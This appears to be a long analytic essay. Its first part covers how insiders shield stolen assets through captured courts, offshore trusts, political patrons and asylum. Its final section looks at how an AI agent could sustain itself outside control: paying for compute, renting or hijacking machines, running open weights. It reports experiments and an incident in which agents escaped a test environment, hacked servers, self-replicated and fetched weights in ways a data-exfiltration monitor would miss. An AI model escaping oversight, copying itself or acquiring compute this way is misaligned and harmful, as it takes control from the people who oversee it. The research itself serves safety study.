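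A later study by the same team, *Are Russian Commercial Courts Biased?* (Lambert-Mogiliansky, Sonin and Zhuravskaya, 2007), compared regions by the quality of their judges. Reorganised firms outperformed firms that were not in bankruptcy where the judges were good, but did worse on sales, productivity and product variety where the judges were poor. The gap was wider under politically popular governors. These results make it less plausible that the courts merely received different kinds of cases, since the quality of the judges should not then have mattered so much. The evidence is statistical and doesn't identify any particular ruling that a governor obtained.

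### Why takers may not want better courts

By July 1994 the Russian government had turned 14,000 medium and large state enterprises, about 70% of Russian industry, into joint-stock companies. Reformers expected the new owners to demand good courts and lobby for laws to protect their property. But in a 1999 survey, about three quarters of firms in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova and Kyrgyzstan said they did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property rights.

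The economists Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *After the Big Bang?*, offer an explanation based on whether owners build up their companies or strip their assets. Owners who build want the rule of law because they need enforceable contracts, while owners who strip assets have no use for it and may oppose it because it would limit what they can take. As more owners strip assets, support for the rule of law falls, and it becomes less likely to be established. That makes building less profitable, so still more owners strip assets.

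Their numerical example shows how far this can go. Owners differ in how much they can get by stripping, from 0 to 1, spread evenly. Building is worth 1 under the rule of law and 0.25 without it. If a fraction *x* of owners don't support the rule of law, it arrives with probability (1 − *x*)². The expected value of building is therefore

0.25 + 0.75(1 − *x*)²

and everyone who can get more than this by stripping will strip. If all owners expect all the others to build, building is worth 1 and nobody strips. But suppose they expect 10% to strip. The value of building falls to about 0.86, so 14% strip. Once owners expect 14%, about 20% strip, and the fraction keeps rising until it reaches two thirds. The chance of getting the rule of law is then only one in nine, although every owner would do at least as well by building under it as by stripping without it.

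In this example the rule of law would not reduce what strippers can take, so they have no reason to fight it and simply don't support it. They have a reason to oppose it only in the fuller version of the model, where law makes stripping harder. Hoff and Stiglitz also assume that no owner is powerful enough to buy special treatment. They regard this assumption as favourable to reform, but some owners in Russia plainly had that power.

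Konstantin Sonin, who also worked on the bankruptcy studies, starts with those owners. In *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (Sonin, 2002), people protect their property privately when the state doesn't, by hiring guards or lawyers or by cultivating officials. Rich people can afford more of this protection, and can use it to take from others as well. After everyone has grabbed what they can, a person's productive capital is

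*k* × *h*^*θ* × *g*

Here *k* is what the person invested in production (unrelated to the *k* in the diversion model), *h* is what they spent on private protection, and *g* adjusts the total so that grabbing creates no new capital. The exponent *θ* measures how much private protection matters. With perfect public protection, *θ* is zero and people keep what they invested.

In the model, everyone invests the same share of their wealth and spends the same share on protection. If one person is four times as rich as another and *θ* is zero, the richer one ends up with 80% of their combined capital. That share rises to 89% when *θ* is 0.5 and 94% when *θ* is 1. The total shrinks, because money spent on protection produces nothing, so the richer person gains only if the larger share makes up for the loss. Sonin proves that it does for people above a certain level of wealth, who therefore do not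 want full protection of property rights. People below that level do want it. If someone rich enough decides policy, the country can get stuck with weak property rights and slow growth. In a later article for a general audience, Sonin concluded that "the rich do not need independent courts or efficient bureaucrats".

Both theories have to explain why people who grew rich under weak courts at home often move their money to countries with strong ones. From 1995 to 2001, more than $15 billion to $20 billion, about 5% of GDP, left Russia each year. If these people simply disliked secure property rights, they would have kept their money away from courts that enforce them.

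Hoff and Stiglitz see this behaviour as part of the explanation. An owner who strips a company in a lawless country would normally fear that somebody stronger will take the proceeds. Free movement of capital removes that fear, because the owner can send the money to a country where courts protect it. An owner who builds a factory can't move it abroad, so he still bears the whole risk of weak law. Open capital markets therefore make stripping more attractive than building and reduce the demand for better courts at home.

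Sonin's reasoning extends to foreign countries, though his model doesn't include them. A magnate's guards and friendly officials help him in Moscow but are of little use in Zurich, where he is an ordinary depositor who gains from public protection like anyone else. His view of courts at home can change too. Sonin recounts that the Russian oligarchs rarely fought one another until 1997, when they clashed over Svyazinvest, a telecommunications holding company. One side then announced that it was fighting for the rule of law. So magnates seem to prefer weak courts only as long as they expect to benefit from them.

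Strong foreign courts have a drawback for the taker, however. The people she took from can use them as well.

### Trusts and the claim of impossibility

In an asset-protection trust, the owner transfers assets to a trustee in a jurisdiction that makes it hard for creditors to reach them, but remains one of the people who may benefit from them. The Cook Islands, a small self-governing country in the Pacific, became the best-known location for these trusts. Its courts do not enforce foreign judgments against them. A creditor has to sue again locally, within a short time limit, and prove beyond reasonable doubt that the owner meant to defraud that particular creditor.

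A court in the owner's own country can still order her to bring the money back and jail her for contempt if she refuses. But the jailing is meant to make her comply, so a person who cannot comply has a defence. Many trusts are designed to provide this defence through a duress clause, which requires the trustee to ignore the owner's instructions if a court has forced her to give them. She then sends the instruction, the trustee refuses, and she tells the judge she has done all she can.

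Denyse and Michael Anderson tried this in *FTC v. Affordable Media*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 1999. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused them of running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The alleged scheme promised a 50% return within 60 to 90 days from products sold on television. The Andersons had put their commissions into a Cook Islands trust. When a judge ordered them to return the money to the United States, they faxed the trustee to request it. The trustee declared an event of duress, removed them as co-trustees and kept the money. The judge jailed them for contempt.

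The appeals court upheld the decision because it did not believe that the Andersons had lost control. They were also the trust's "protectors", with power to decide whether an event of duress had occurred, and they had earlier drawn more than $1 million from the trust to pay taxes. The court required them to prove impossibility, and thought this burden should be especially heavy where the trust's whole purpose was to frustrate American courts. Because they had not met it, the court did not have to decide whether people can rely on an impossibility they created themselves.

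Stephan Lawrence moved about $7 million into an offshore trust shortly before losing a $20.4 million arbitration. He was jailed for contempt in 1999 and stayed there for about seven years without handing over the money. In 2002, a federal appeals court held in his bankruptcy case that he could not use impossibility as a defense because he had created it himself. Contempt gives a judge power over the owner but not over a foreign trustee. It therefore works only on someone the court can jail and who wants to be released, so it fails against fugitives and would also fail against an AI agent that ignored the order.

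### PrivatBank in London

Ihor Kolomoisky and Gennadiy Bogolyubov were the main owners of PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, until the state took it over in December 2016 to prevent its collapse. A year later the bank sued both men in London, along with six English and British Virgin Islands companies that it said they controlled, alleging a $1.9 billion fraud. PrivatBank said that in 2013 and 2014 it had lent money to Ukrainian companies, which sent the money to the English and Virgin Islands companies as advance payment for goods that never arrived. The loans and supply contracts gave each transfer an apparent business purpose, much as the lease did for the Peronnet family.

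The former owners had some success in Ukraine, where a Kyiv court declared the nationalisation unlawful in April 2019. But in 2020 parliament passed a law to stop former owners from getting failed banks back. In London, the High Court froze the men's assets worldwide in December 2017, up to a limit of more than $2.5 billion. A year later a judge ruled that the case did not belong in England, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2019. The English companies, which had been used to move the money out of the bank's reach, helped the bank to sue because they helped to connect a dispute between Ukrainians to an English court.

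After a trial in 2023, the High Court found for PrivatBank on 30 July 2025. The judge applied Ukrainian law and held both men liable for the fraud. In November 2025 the court set the amount they owed at about $3 billion, including interest and costs.

The judgment makes the two men the bank's debtors, but it does not transfer any property to the bank. PrivatBank has to find their assets, prove that the men own them where a company or nominee holds the title, and ask the local courts to enforce the English judgment. The freezing order gives the bank no priority over their other creditors.

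## Protection from prosecution

PrivatBank's victory in London may cost its former owners a great deal of money, but it can't send them to prison, because the bank sued in a civil court. A prison sentence requires a criminal case, which a prosecutor usually has to bring. In many countries, politicians appoint prosecutors and set their budgets. An insider who fears prison therefore has good reason to build ties with politicians or become one, and if that fails, she can leave the country.

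### A patron, a seat or a passport

A patron may be a minister, a party leader or a businessman the president listens to. The insider pays him in cash, a share of the business or services such as friendly television coverage, and he discourages investigations. He can protect her without winning an acquittal if the police never open a file, or if a prosecutor takes no action on it until the time limit for charges has passed. He can withdraw his help whenever he likes, because courts won't enforce an agreement to obstruct justice.

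In many countries, an insider can protect herself by winning a seat in parliament, because nobody may arrest or charge a member without parliament's permission. The rule exists to stop governments from locking up their opponents, but it also protects members who have stolen money. To win a seat, the insider can run an election campaign or donate to a party that will put her high on its list. Immunity usually only delays the case, because prosecutors can resume it when she leaves office. They can act sooner if parliament votes to lift her immunity, so she also needs the continued support of enough colleagues.

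A foreign state can protect an insider by refusing to extradite her, or hand her over to the state that wants to prosecute her. Extradition treaties normally require the alleged act to be a crime in both countries, and they let the host state refuse if it considers the charge political. Some states, including Russia, don't extradite their own citizens, so becoming a citizen may be enough to protect her. She may secure refuge by investing in the country or making herself useful to its government. She has to give up most travel, because police in any other country may arrest her. The host government can also end her protection by cancelling her residence permit or handing her over in exchange for something it wants more. The same rules protect people fleeing persecution, and a host state can't always distinguish them from people fleeing with stolen money.

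### The price of a roof

Patrons and clients rarely describe their dealings in public, but two of them did so in a London court after they fell out. Boris Berezovsky, a businessman with influence over President Boris Yeltsin, sued the oil magnate Roman Abramovich for more than $5.6 billion. Most of the claim concerned the oil company Sibneft. Berezovsky said that he and an associate, Badri Patarkatsishvili, had been entitled to half of the three men's joint interest in Sibneft, and that Abramovich had used threats to make them sell for too little. Abramovich replied that they had never owned any of it, and that he had paid them for protection, known in Russian as *krysha*, or "roof".

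In *Berezovsky v Abramovich*, the judge, Elizabeth Gloster, describes krysha as a system of obligations based on power, which people use when they can't rely on the law (Gloster, 2012). The historical experts on both sides largely agreed about what the word meant. Criminal gangs sold krysha in the early 1990s, keeping other gangs away from a business, collecting its debts and settling its disputes. Later, officials and politicians sold it too. A political patron obtained favourable decisions for his client and shielded him from arbitrary action by the state, and the client's visible connection to a powerful man deterred other attackers. No court would enforce the arrangement. Abramovich also said that the client could not simply end it, and that the patron might regard himself as owning the client. Berezovsky disputed this, but the judge believed Abramovich.

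Abramovich wanted to merge a state oil producer and a refinery into one company, run it himself and sell its oil through his own trading companies. According to Abramovich's evidence, Berezovsky asked for about $30 million a year to support the project. Most of the money was for ORT, the television channel his political influence depended on. Abramovich's trading companies were then earning about $40 million a year, and he expected about $100 million if the plan worked. Berezovsky demanded the first payment before he had done anything. One of Abramovich's employees recalled delivering about $5 million to Berezovsky in several instalments, carrying the banknotes in a holdall.

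The table gives the payments as Abramovich's side reported them. Except for 2000, the figures are estimates, because most of the records no longer existed. Berezovsky denied receiving anything in 1995 under their deal but did not seriously dispute the figures for later years.

| Year | Payments to Berezovsky and Patarkatsishvili ($ million) | Sibneft's profit or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 20–30 | −206 |
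| 1996 | 80–85 | −2.3 |
| 1997 | 70 | 68 |
| 1998 | 50 | 36 |
| 1999 | 50 | 315 |
| 2000 | 490 | 675 |

The payments did not match an equal split of Sibneft's profits. In 1996 the two men received at least $80 million although Sibneft made a loss, and in 1999 their payments stayed the same although its profit rose almost ninefold. Berezovsky objected that Russian oil companies commonly moved profits to related firms, so their audited accounts understated what they earned. The judge found no proof that Sibneft had done so improperly.

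Gloster dismissed Berezovsky's claim against Abramovich. Her *Executive Summary of the Full Judgment of Gloster J* (2012) concludes that the two sides renegotiated the payments each year, that Berezovsky had no right to shares or profits, and that Abramovich had made no threats. She considered Berezovsky an unreliable and at times deliberately dishonest witness, and Abramovich a truthful one.

Much of the case's evidence about krysha therefore comes from Abramovich, who might have owed Berezovsky billions if the court had found that they were partners. Gloster doubted that she had heard the full story of the three men's business. But Abramovich's account was unflattering to him, and his lawyer accepted that he had taken part in a corrupt deal. Abramovich was also buying much more than protection from prosecution, since he would probably not have gained control of the company without Berezovsky's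 influence.

### What connections are worth to a firm

Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, used share prices in Indonesia to estimate what political connections are worth. One client's payments can't show their value in general, and a firm's profits are a poor guide because a well-connected firm may spend much of what it gains on keeping its connections. President Suharto had held power in Indonesia for three decades, and most of the valuable connections led to him. If investors thought a firm depended on Suharto, its shares should have fallen when they heard he was ill.

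A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the 25 largest Indonesian business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. Companies belonging to Suharto's children scored 5. Fisman applied the ratings to 79 listed firms and tracked their share prices through six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about Suharto's health reached the market.

The dependent firms did worse in all six. In July 1996, each extra point on the scale was associated with a return about 0.95 percentage points lower, so a firm rated 5 returned nearly four percentage points less than a firm rated 1. The gap widened when the news was more alarming. For every 1% the Jakarta market fell, after adjusting for movements elsewhere in Asia, a firm's return was about a further 0.28 percentage points lower for each point on the scale.

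These episodes only made it more likely that Suharto would lose power. To estimate the effect of his sudden death, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would fall, and their most common answer was 20%. Each additional point on the dependence scale would then lower a firm's stock return by about 5.8 percentage points (0.19 + 0.28 × 20), so the most dependent firms would lose about 23 points more than the least dependent, four points below them on the scale. Fisman warns that this calculation goes far beyond the episodes he observed. Suharto did lose power in May 1998, but too much else happened at the same time to isolate the effect.

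The estimate covers every benefit investors saw in a connection to Suharto, and nobody can say how much of it was protection from prosecution. The ratings were also the consultants' subjective judgments. Still, investors clearly believed that part of these firms' value depended on Suharto, who was in his seventies.

Public office can also benefit an insider's firm financially. The political scientist David Szakonyi studied 2,703 Russian firms whose directors ran for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013. He compared firms whose directors narrowly won with firms whose directors narrowly lost, reasoning that chance largely decides close races, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. He reported in 2018 that a win raised a firm's revenue by about 60% and its profitability by about 15% over one term. The firms seemed to benefit from access to officials rather than from easier credit.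 Szakonyi did not measure whether winning helped directors avoid investigation, but his findings suggest that an insider who runs for office to gain immunity may recover the cost of her campaign through her firm.

### A billion dollars from three banks

In November 2014 it emerged that about $1 billion was missing from three Moldovan banks (Banca de Economii, Banca Socială and Unibank). That was about an eighth of the country's annual GDP, according to AP's *A Moldovan oligarch and ex-opposition leader gets a 19-year sentence* (2026). Investigators working for the central bank found that much of the money had been lent to companies linked to Ilan Shor, a young businessman who had chaired Banca de Economii's board. The money left through shell companies and Latvian bank accounts. The state had kept the banks running with emergency loans, and later converted the cost into public debt that taxpayers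 would repay over 25 years. Shor denies wrongdoing.

The first prominent politician arrested was Vlad Filat, a former prime minister. In October 2015 the prosecutor general asked parliament to lift Filat's immunity, relying on a statement in which Shor said he had bribed Filat. Parliament agreed, and officers arrested Filat in the parliament building the same day. In 2016 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

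Filat's great rival was Vladimir Plahotniuc, one of the richest men in Moldova. He led the Democratic Party, the dominant party in government, from the end of 2016 to mid-2019. His accusers say he secretly controlled key state institutions, Spotmedia's *The oligarch pro-Russian Vladimir Plahotniuc, sentenced to 19 years in prison* reports. He says he is innocent and calls his prosecution political retaliation, according to Reuters' *Moldovan tycoon Plahotniuc sentenced to 19 years in fraud case* (2026).

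The evidence that he controlled prosecutors and judges is mostly circumstantial and comes from whom they pursued and when. Filat's case took them less than a year. A court sentenced Shor to seven and a half years in June 2017 but left him free while he appealed. The appeal was still undecided two years later, when the Democrats lost power. Meanwhile, Shor served as a mayor and in February 2019 won a seat in parliament, which also gave him immunity. But slow appeals are common in honest courts too, and Shor had cooperated with prosecutors, which often earns a defendant some leniency.

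The events of June 2019 are harder to explain innocently. When Plahotniuc's opponents formed a government, the Constitutional Court declared it unlawful. On 14 June his Democratic Party gave up power, and the next day the court annulled its rulings. Plahotniuc and Shor both left the country that month.

Plahotniuc avoided arrest for six years. Police then arrested him at Athens airport on an Interpol alert, according to AFP's *Moldovan oligarch sentenced to 19 years in prison over $1bn fraud* (2026), and Greece extradited him in September 2025. On 22 April 2026 a court in Chișinău, the capital, convicted him of fraud, money laundering, and creating and leading a criminal organisation. According to Radio Moldova (2026), it sentenced him to 19 years in prison and ordered him to pay more than 1.1 billion lei, about €56 million. The payment is roughly 6% of what the banks lost.

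The verdict is not final. Prosecutors want a 25-year sentence and the confiscation of $39.2 million and €3.5 million, which the trial court refused, according to Timpul.md's *Dosarul „Frauda bancară”* (2026). Popa's *Apărarea lui Plahotniuc cere rejudecarea de la zero a dosarului „Frauda bancară”* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 16 November, the defence asked for a completely new trial, arguing that the panel of judges had been unlawful and the evidence lacking. Three days earlier, the European Union's top court had upheld the annulment of sanctions that the EU imposed on Plahotniuc in 2023, although he remains on an updated list, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026).

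Shor has done better. A Moldovan appeal court raised his sentence to 15 years in April 2023, but he was abroad, and Russia now protects him. In November 2026 Moldova's chief anti-corruption prosecutor announced that Russia had refused, for "security reasons", to notify Shor of an indictment over illegal party funding, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Rusia a refuzat să-i comunice lui Ilan Șor învinuirea în dosarul ALDE* (2026). The prosecutor said the refusal at least allowed him to move towards a trial without Shor.

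In return, Shor provides political services. In a Russian-language investigation introduced in *Как Илан Шор стал незаменимым человеком для Кремля* (Шоларь, 2026), journalists call him one of the Kremlin's most notable informal agents and say they found evidence that some of the money for his ventures came from entities belonging to Abramovich. In October 2026 Moldova's supreme court let stand a ruling that Eurasia, an organisation Shor controls, is extremist (Vlas, 2026, *CSJ a menținut decizia Curții de Apel*).

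The bank fraud seems to have mattered little to Russia. Courts have convicted both men over it, yet Russia shelters one and has tried to prosecute the other, Plahotniuc. In June 2019 it charged him in absentia with organising a criminal association and smuggling drugs, according to Logos Press' *Plahotniuc sentenced to 19 years over bank fraud in Moldova* (2026).

### Depending on one person

An insider can bargain over the price of protection before she takes anything, but her bargaining position weakens once she has. The controller in La Porta and colleagues' model would pay up to 8.75% of each year's profits for help that lets her divert 35% of them instead of 10%. After ten years she has taken three and a half years' worth of profits, and if her patron abandons her, she could lose all of it and go to prison. He can now demand far more than 8.75%, and she can't go to court to stop him.

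Abramovich's payments are consistent with this, though they also rose because he had become much richer. He paid by far the most in 2000, the year his patron, Berezovsky, quarrelled publicly with the new president, Vladimir Putin, and fled to France on 30 October. A patron's fall doesn't necessarily free the client from paying him. Abramovich still felt bound by the arrangement and agreed in 2001 to pay Berezovsky and Patarkatsishvili another $1.3 billion, which Gloster found was a final lump sum to discharge his krysha obligations. The recipients signed a sham agreement to sell Sibneft shares so that the payment would pass the receiving British bank's money-laundering checks.

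Berezovsky now needed protection himself. Britain granted him asylum in 2003, and Abramovich accepted in the London case that Berezovsky would have had difficulty getting a fair trial in Russia. Asylum didn't protect him from civil claims. In *Joint Stock Company (Aeroflot – Russian Airlines) v Berezovsky*, the airline went to the English courts in 2012 to enforce Russian judgments that held him liable for defrauding it.

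People who hold state power can also seize a business instead of selling it protection. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos. The following year they auctioned its largest production unit to collect disputed taxes, and the unit ended up with Rosneft, a state oil company. Political protection does little to stop the people who provide it from taking the business, and an insider who acquired it through a crooked deal gives them an easy pretext.

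Even a loyal patron must stay in power for a long time to protect an insider from prosecution. More than 11 years passed between the Moldovan theft and Plahotniuc's sentence. A patron with a 10% chance of losing power each year has only about a 31% chance of lasting 11 years. A captured commercial court has the same weakness if its judges obey a single governor. Public campaigns to keep an AI model running don't have this weakness because they depend on many supporters.

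An insider can reduce the risk of prosecution by arranging a second source of protection before the first one fails. Shor had a seat in parliament when the Democrats lost power, and later the Kremlin wanted his services. He now depends on the Kremlin, which may not always need him. Jho Low, the fugitive in the 1MDB case, has sought a pardon from the country that charged him. Less prominent people may not need a bargain if nobody looks for them very hard. At least 17 of the 40 Shor accomplices tried in Moldova fled before they were convicted, as Calmis found in *Șor și cei 40 de complici*, and some of them take holidays in Turkey.

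## Compute and model weights

A fugitive insider can live for years on money she took long ago, since keeping it in a hidden account costs almost nothing. An AI agent, by contrast, can act only while its model is running. That requires chips with enough memory to hold the model's weights and enough speed to do billions of calculations for each word it produces. The agent stops if nobody keeps paying for the chips and the power and cooling they need.

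The weights alone are more like the bank balance. Storing them costs little, but they can't earn money while stored, and a dormant agent depends on a person or another agent to run it again.

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers running costs the only intrinsic limit on how far agents could copy themselves. Most other software costs almost nothing to run. His example of agents that never faced this limit is the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They got out of OpenAI's testing environment and into Hugging Face's network, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. They did not copy the weights or look for other compute. As a last resort, someone could have found the right servers and cut the power.

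### When an agent pays its own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would have to achieve to keep running without a sponsor. Over some period, such as a month, its expected revenue must at least cover its operating costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Inference means running the model. Tools are the outside software and services the agent uses, and cloud means rented servers and storage. Transaction costs are the fees for moving money, and retries are what the agent spends on failed attempts. An agent that rents a server to run its own copy of a model pays for inference and cloud in a single bill.

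Covering its costs on average isn't enough to keep an agent running, because it has to pay each bill when it falls due. Suppose that every month an agent's savings either grow or shrink by one month's costs. If the two are equally likely, the agent exactly covers its costs on average but is still certain to go broke eventually. If the chance of a good month is 60%, it earns 20% more than it spends on average. Yet if it starts with three months' costs in reserve, it still has a (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%, chance of eventually going broke. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such an agent to hold reserves.

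They describe four levels of independence. At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and money, and can stop the agent by ending the process or revoking its credentials. A level 2 agent meets the self-funding condition but runs in one place, so its host can shut it down however much money it has. A level 3 agent can also start copies of itself on other servers, and it persists if copies appear faster than anyone removes them. A level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code when markets change or platforms ban it.

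Qu and colleagues argue that the components of a level 4 agent already exist, but they concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long under realistic conditions. Whether an agent can reach even level 2 depends on how much compute costs and how much the agent can earn.

### The price of a server

Renting an H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip still widely used, cost about $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a server with eight H100s costs about $17,000 for a 30-day month (8 × 720 hours × $2.95). Eight of the newer B200 chips, at $9.52 an hour each, cost about $54,800.

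The price also depends on how the customer buys. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate for an H100 at $3.53 an hour, well above the transaction rate. The cloud company Nebius lists the same chip in its *AI Cloud pricing* at $4.50 an hour on demand and from $0.79 for capacity the company can take back. An agent that could tolerate interruptions might rent eight chips from Nebius for as little as $4,550 a month, while one that needed them continuously would pay $25,920.

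These prices can change quickly. The hourly rent for an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. That adds about $3,400 a month to the bill for eight chips. Sometimes there are no chips to rent: in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had some would not give it up. One-year contracts are cheaper (about $2.35 an hour in March), but a supplier has more reason to look closely at a customer who wants one.

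An agent could cut its bill by running a smaller model. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the model fits on one such server only with further compression. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on a single H100, which brings the rent down to about $2,100 a month. But the smaller model will usually be worse at the work the agent does to earn that rent.

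### What agents can earn

The most direct evidence on earnings comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's on the same project, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*. Qu and colleagues rely on that figure, which is now out of date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (the Center first published 16.1%). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the results to July 2026.

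The index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If clients paid only for acceptable work, each attempt by Fable 5 would bring in about $95, so it would make a profit only if an attempt cost less than that on average. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 per project, a cap meant to let most projects finish without reaching it. With a $50 cap, an attempt would bring in about $50 for Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded on 8.3% of projects, and about $38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

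An agent that instead rented the $17,000 server would need 29 accepted projects a month to pay for it. At Fable 5's success rate, it would have to attempt about 180 projects, or six a day. At the original 2.5% rate, it would have needed more than 1,100 attempts. The roughly 150 unhappy clients a month may be a bigger problem than the number of attempts. The agent also could not easily screen out bad work before delivering it. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans had accepted only 6.3%.

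The calculation may still be too pessimistic. An agent could stick to projects that models do well, and some clients would accept slightly worse work at a fraction of the price. Models have also improved since July. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about two thirds of the requirements, though a client might not pay a proportional share of the fee for an incomplete job.

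Agents can also earn money without freelancing. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Renting a single H100 for that week would cost almost $500 at November's price, but they also cite a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. Instead of renting whole chips, an agent can buy the use of a model from a company that shares its chips among many customers. The income from the blog posts might then cover the bill, though the company could cut off the agent at any time.

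Ball expects competition among agents to drive earnings from online gig work down to subsistence. An agent in hiding may not earn even that much, because legitimate businesses can run the same models without paying to stay hidden, and competition from them could push the price of the work below what the agent needs. Ball thinks many agents will turn to crime, which sometimes pays better, though he is unsure how common this will be.

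A human sponsor could pay the agent's rent for the first few months, giving it the reserve it needs to survive bad months. Ball has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release self-supporting agents deliberately. Others may do it for profit. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which the agent's copies pass part of their earnings to the developer, and expect these to appear before fully independent agents.

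### Whose machines

An agent can run on its employer's machines, rented or hijacked machines, or hardware that it or an accomplice owns. These options differ in how much compute they offer and who is likely to notice the agent.

If the employer is an AI developer, its machines offer by far the most compute, and the agent doesn't pay for them. The agent may want more of them even if it doesn't want to escape, because extra processors help with hard problems. 80,000 Hours explains that training rewards agents for being aggressive about solving the problems they are given, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. The employer is also in the best position to notice an agent taking more compute, since it owns the machines and can log everything that runs on them, but the logs are of little use if nobody reads them.

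An agent that rents machines is limited by its money and by the supply of machines. The cloud company can see the account, the payments and how heavily the customer uses the chips, and it may check the customer's identity. It can't necessarily tell a rogue agent from a small company running a chatbot, because both run a language model day and night. An agent could spread its work over several suppliers to avoid being a large customer of any one of them, but it would then have more accounts to maintain and more chances to make a mistake.

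An agent that hijacks machines pays no rent and has no supplier to satisfy, but it has difficulty finding machines worth taking. Most computers lack a chip that can run a capable model. Companies that own such chips tend to keep them busy, so they may quickly notice that a job has slowed down or that a machine is working when it should be idle. They can then disconnect the machine without asking anyone.

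Owning hardware best protects an agent from being cut off by a supplier, but it requires a large upfront payment and people to receive, install and repair the chips. A few machines in an office could look like any other small business's equipment. A large installation would need a building and a power connection, and the electricity company would know where it was.

### Weights anyone can download

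An agent that obtains compute also needs a model to run on it. An agent based on a closed model would have to steal its own weights, and Redwood Research hopes that limits on outgoing data would expose the theft. These limits don't help when the weights are already public. Using an open model also wouldn't look suspicious in itself. In late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of the use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

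An agent based on a closed model could also leave its own weights behind and set up an open model to continue its work. If its goal is in its instructions, it can pass them to the open model along with its notes and passwords. If its goal came from training, the open model won't share it and may not follow the agent's instructions. The agent would then have the same problem as any principal who delegates to someone with different aims.

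Experiments in 2026 tested whether models could carry out such a move. Most earlier tests gave the model access to the target computer or examined the necessary skills separately. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and install a complete working copy of a model there. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and let a language model choose its attacks.

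| Experiment | Setting | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | One vulnerable server | Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 19% of runs (9 of 47) |
| Air and colleagues | One vulnerable server | Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 33% (16 of 48) |
| Air and colleagues | One vulnerable server, installing Qwen | GPT-5.4 (closed) | 33% (12 of 36) |
| Air and colleagues | One vulnerable server, installing Qwen | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 81% (29 of 36) |
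| Guan and colleagues | Isolated network of 33 machines, 15 runs of seven days | An open model on one chip | Copies on 61.8% of machines on average |

The percentages for single servers leave out runs where the model refused. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but refusals were common. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7% and 15%, while Opus 4.6's falls only to 73%.

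Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They set up four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one prompt on the first server, Qwen3.6-27B spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help. This was a demonstration, and most attempts at such a chain would probably fail. When the researchers measured the steps separately in the laboratory with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% on the second server and 6% on the third.

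In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did so most often. A developer watching for a very large outgoing file would not have detected these transfers.

These results also suggest how much an agent loses by relying on an open model. At 81% per attempt, an agent has about a 53% chance of taking three similar servers in a row, while at 33% its chance is under 4%. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because the closed models did the whole job in one session, whereas the open ones handed the copying over to a second agent. Qwen3.5-122B failed most often at this handover. The open models are also catching up. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best closed models when it was released in November 2025, succeeded in 16% of runs, and within about half a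 year a small open model had reached twice that rate.

All the servers in these tests were easy targets, each with one known type of weakness and no defences. They also had chips suited to running the model, which few servers on the internet have.

Guan and colleagues tested the worm in more varied conditions, on a network of Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, all with weaknesses common in company networks. On average it gained elevated access to 23 of the 33 machines and installed itself on 20, with copies making further copies for up to seven generations. Machines with a suitable chip ran the language model, and the rest sent queries to those machines. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings.

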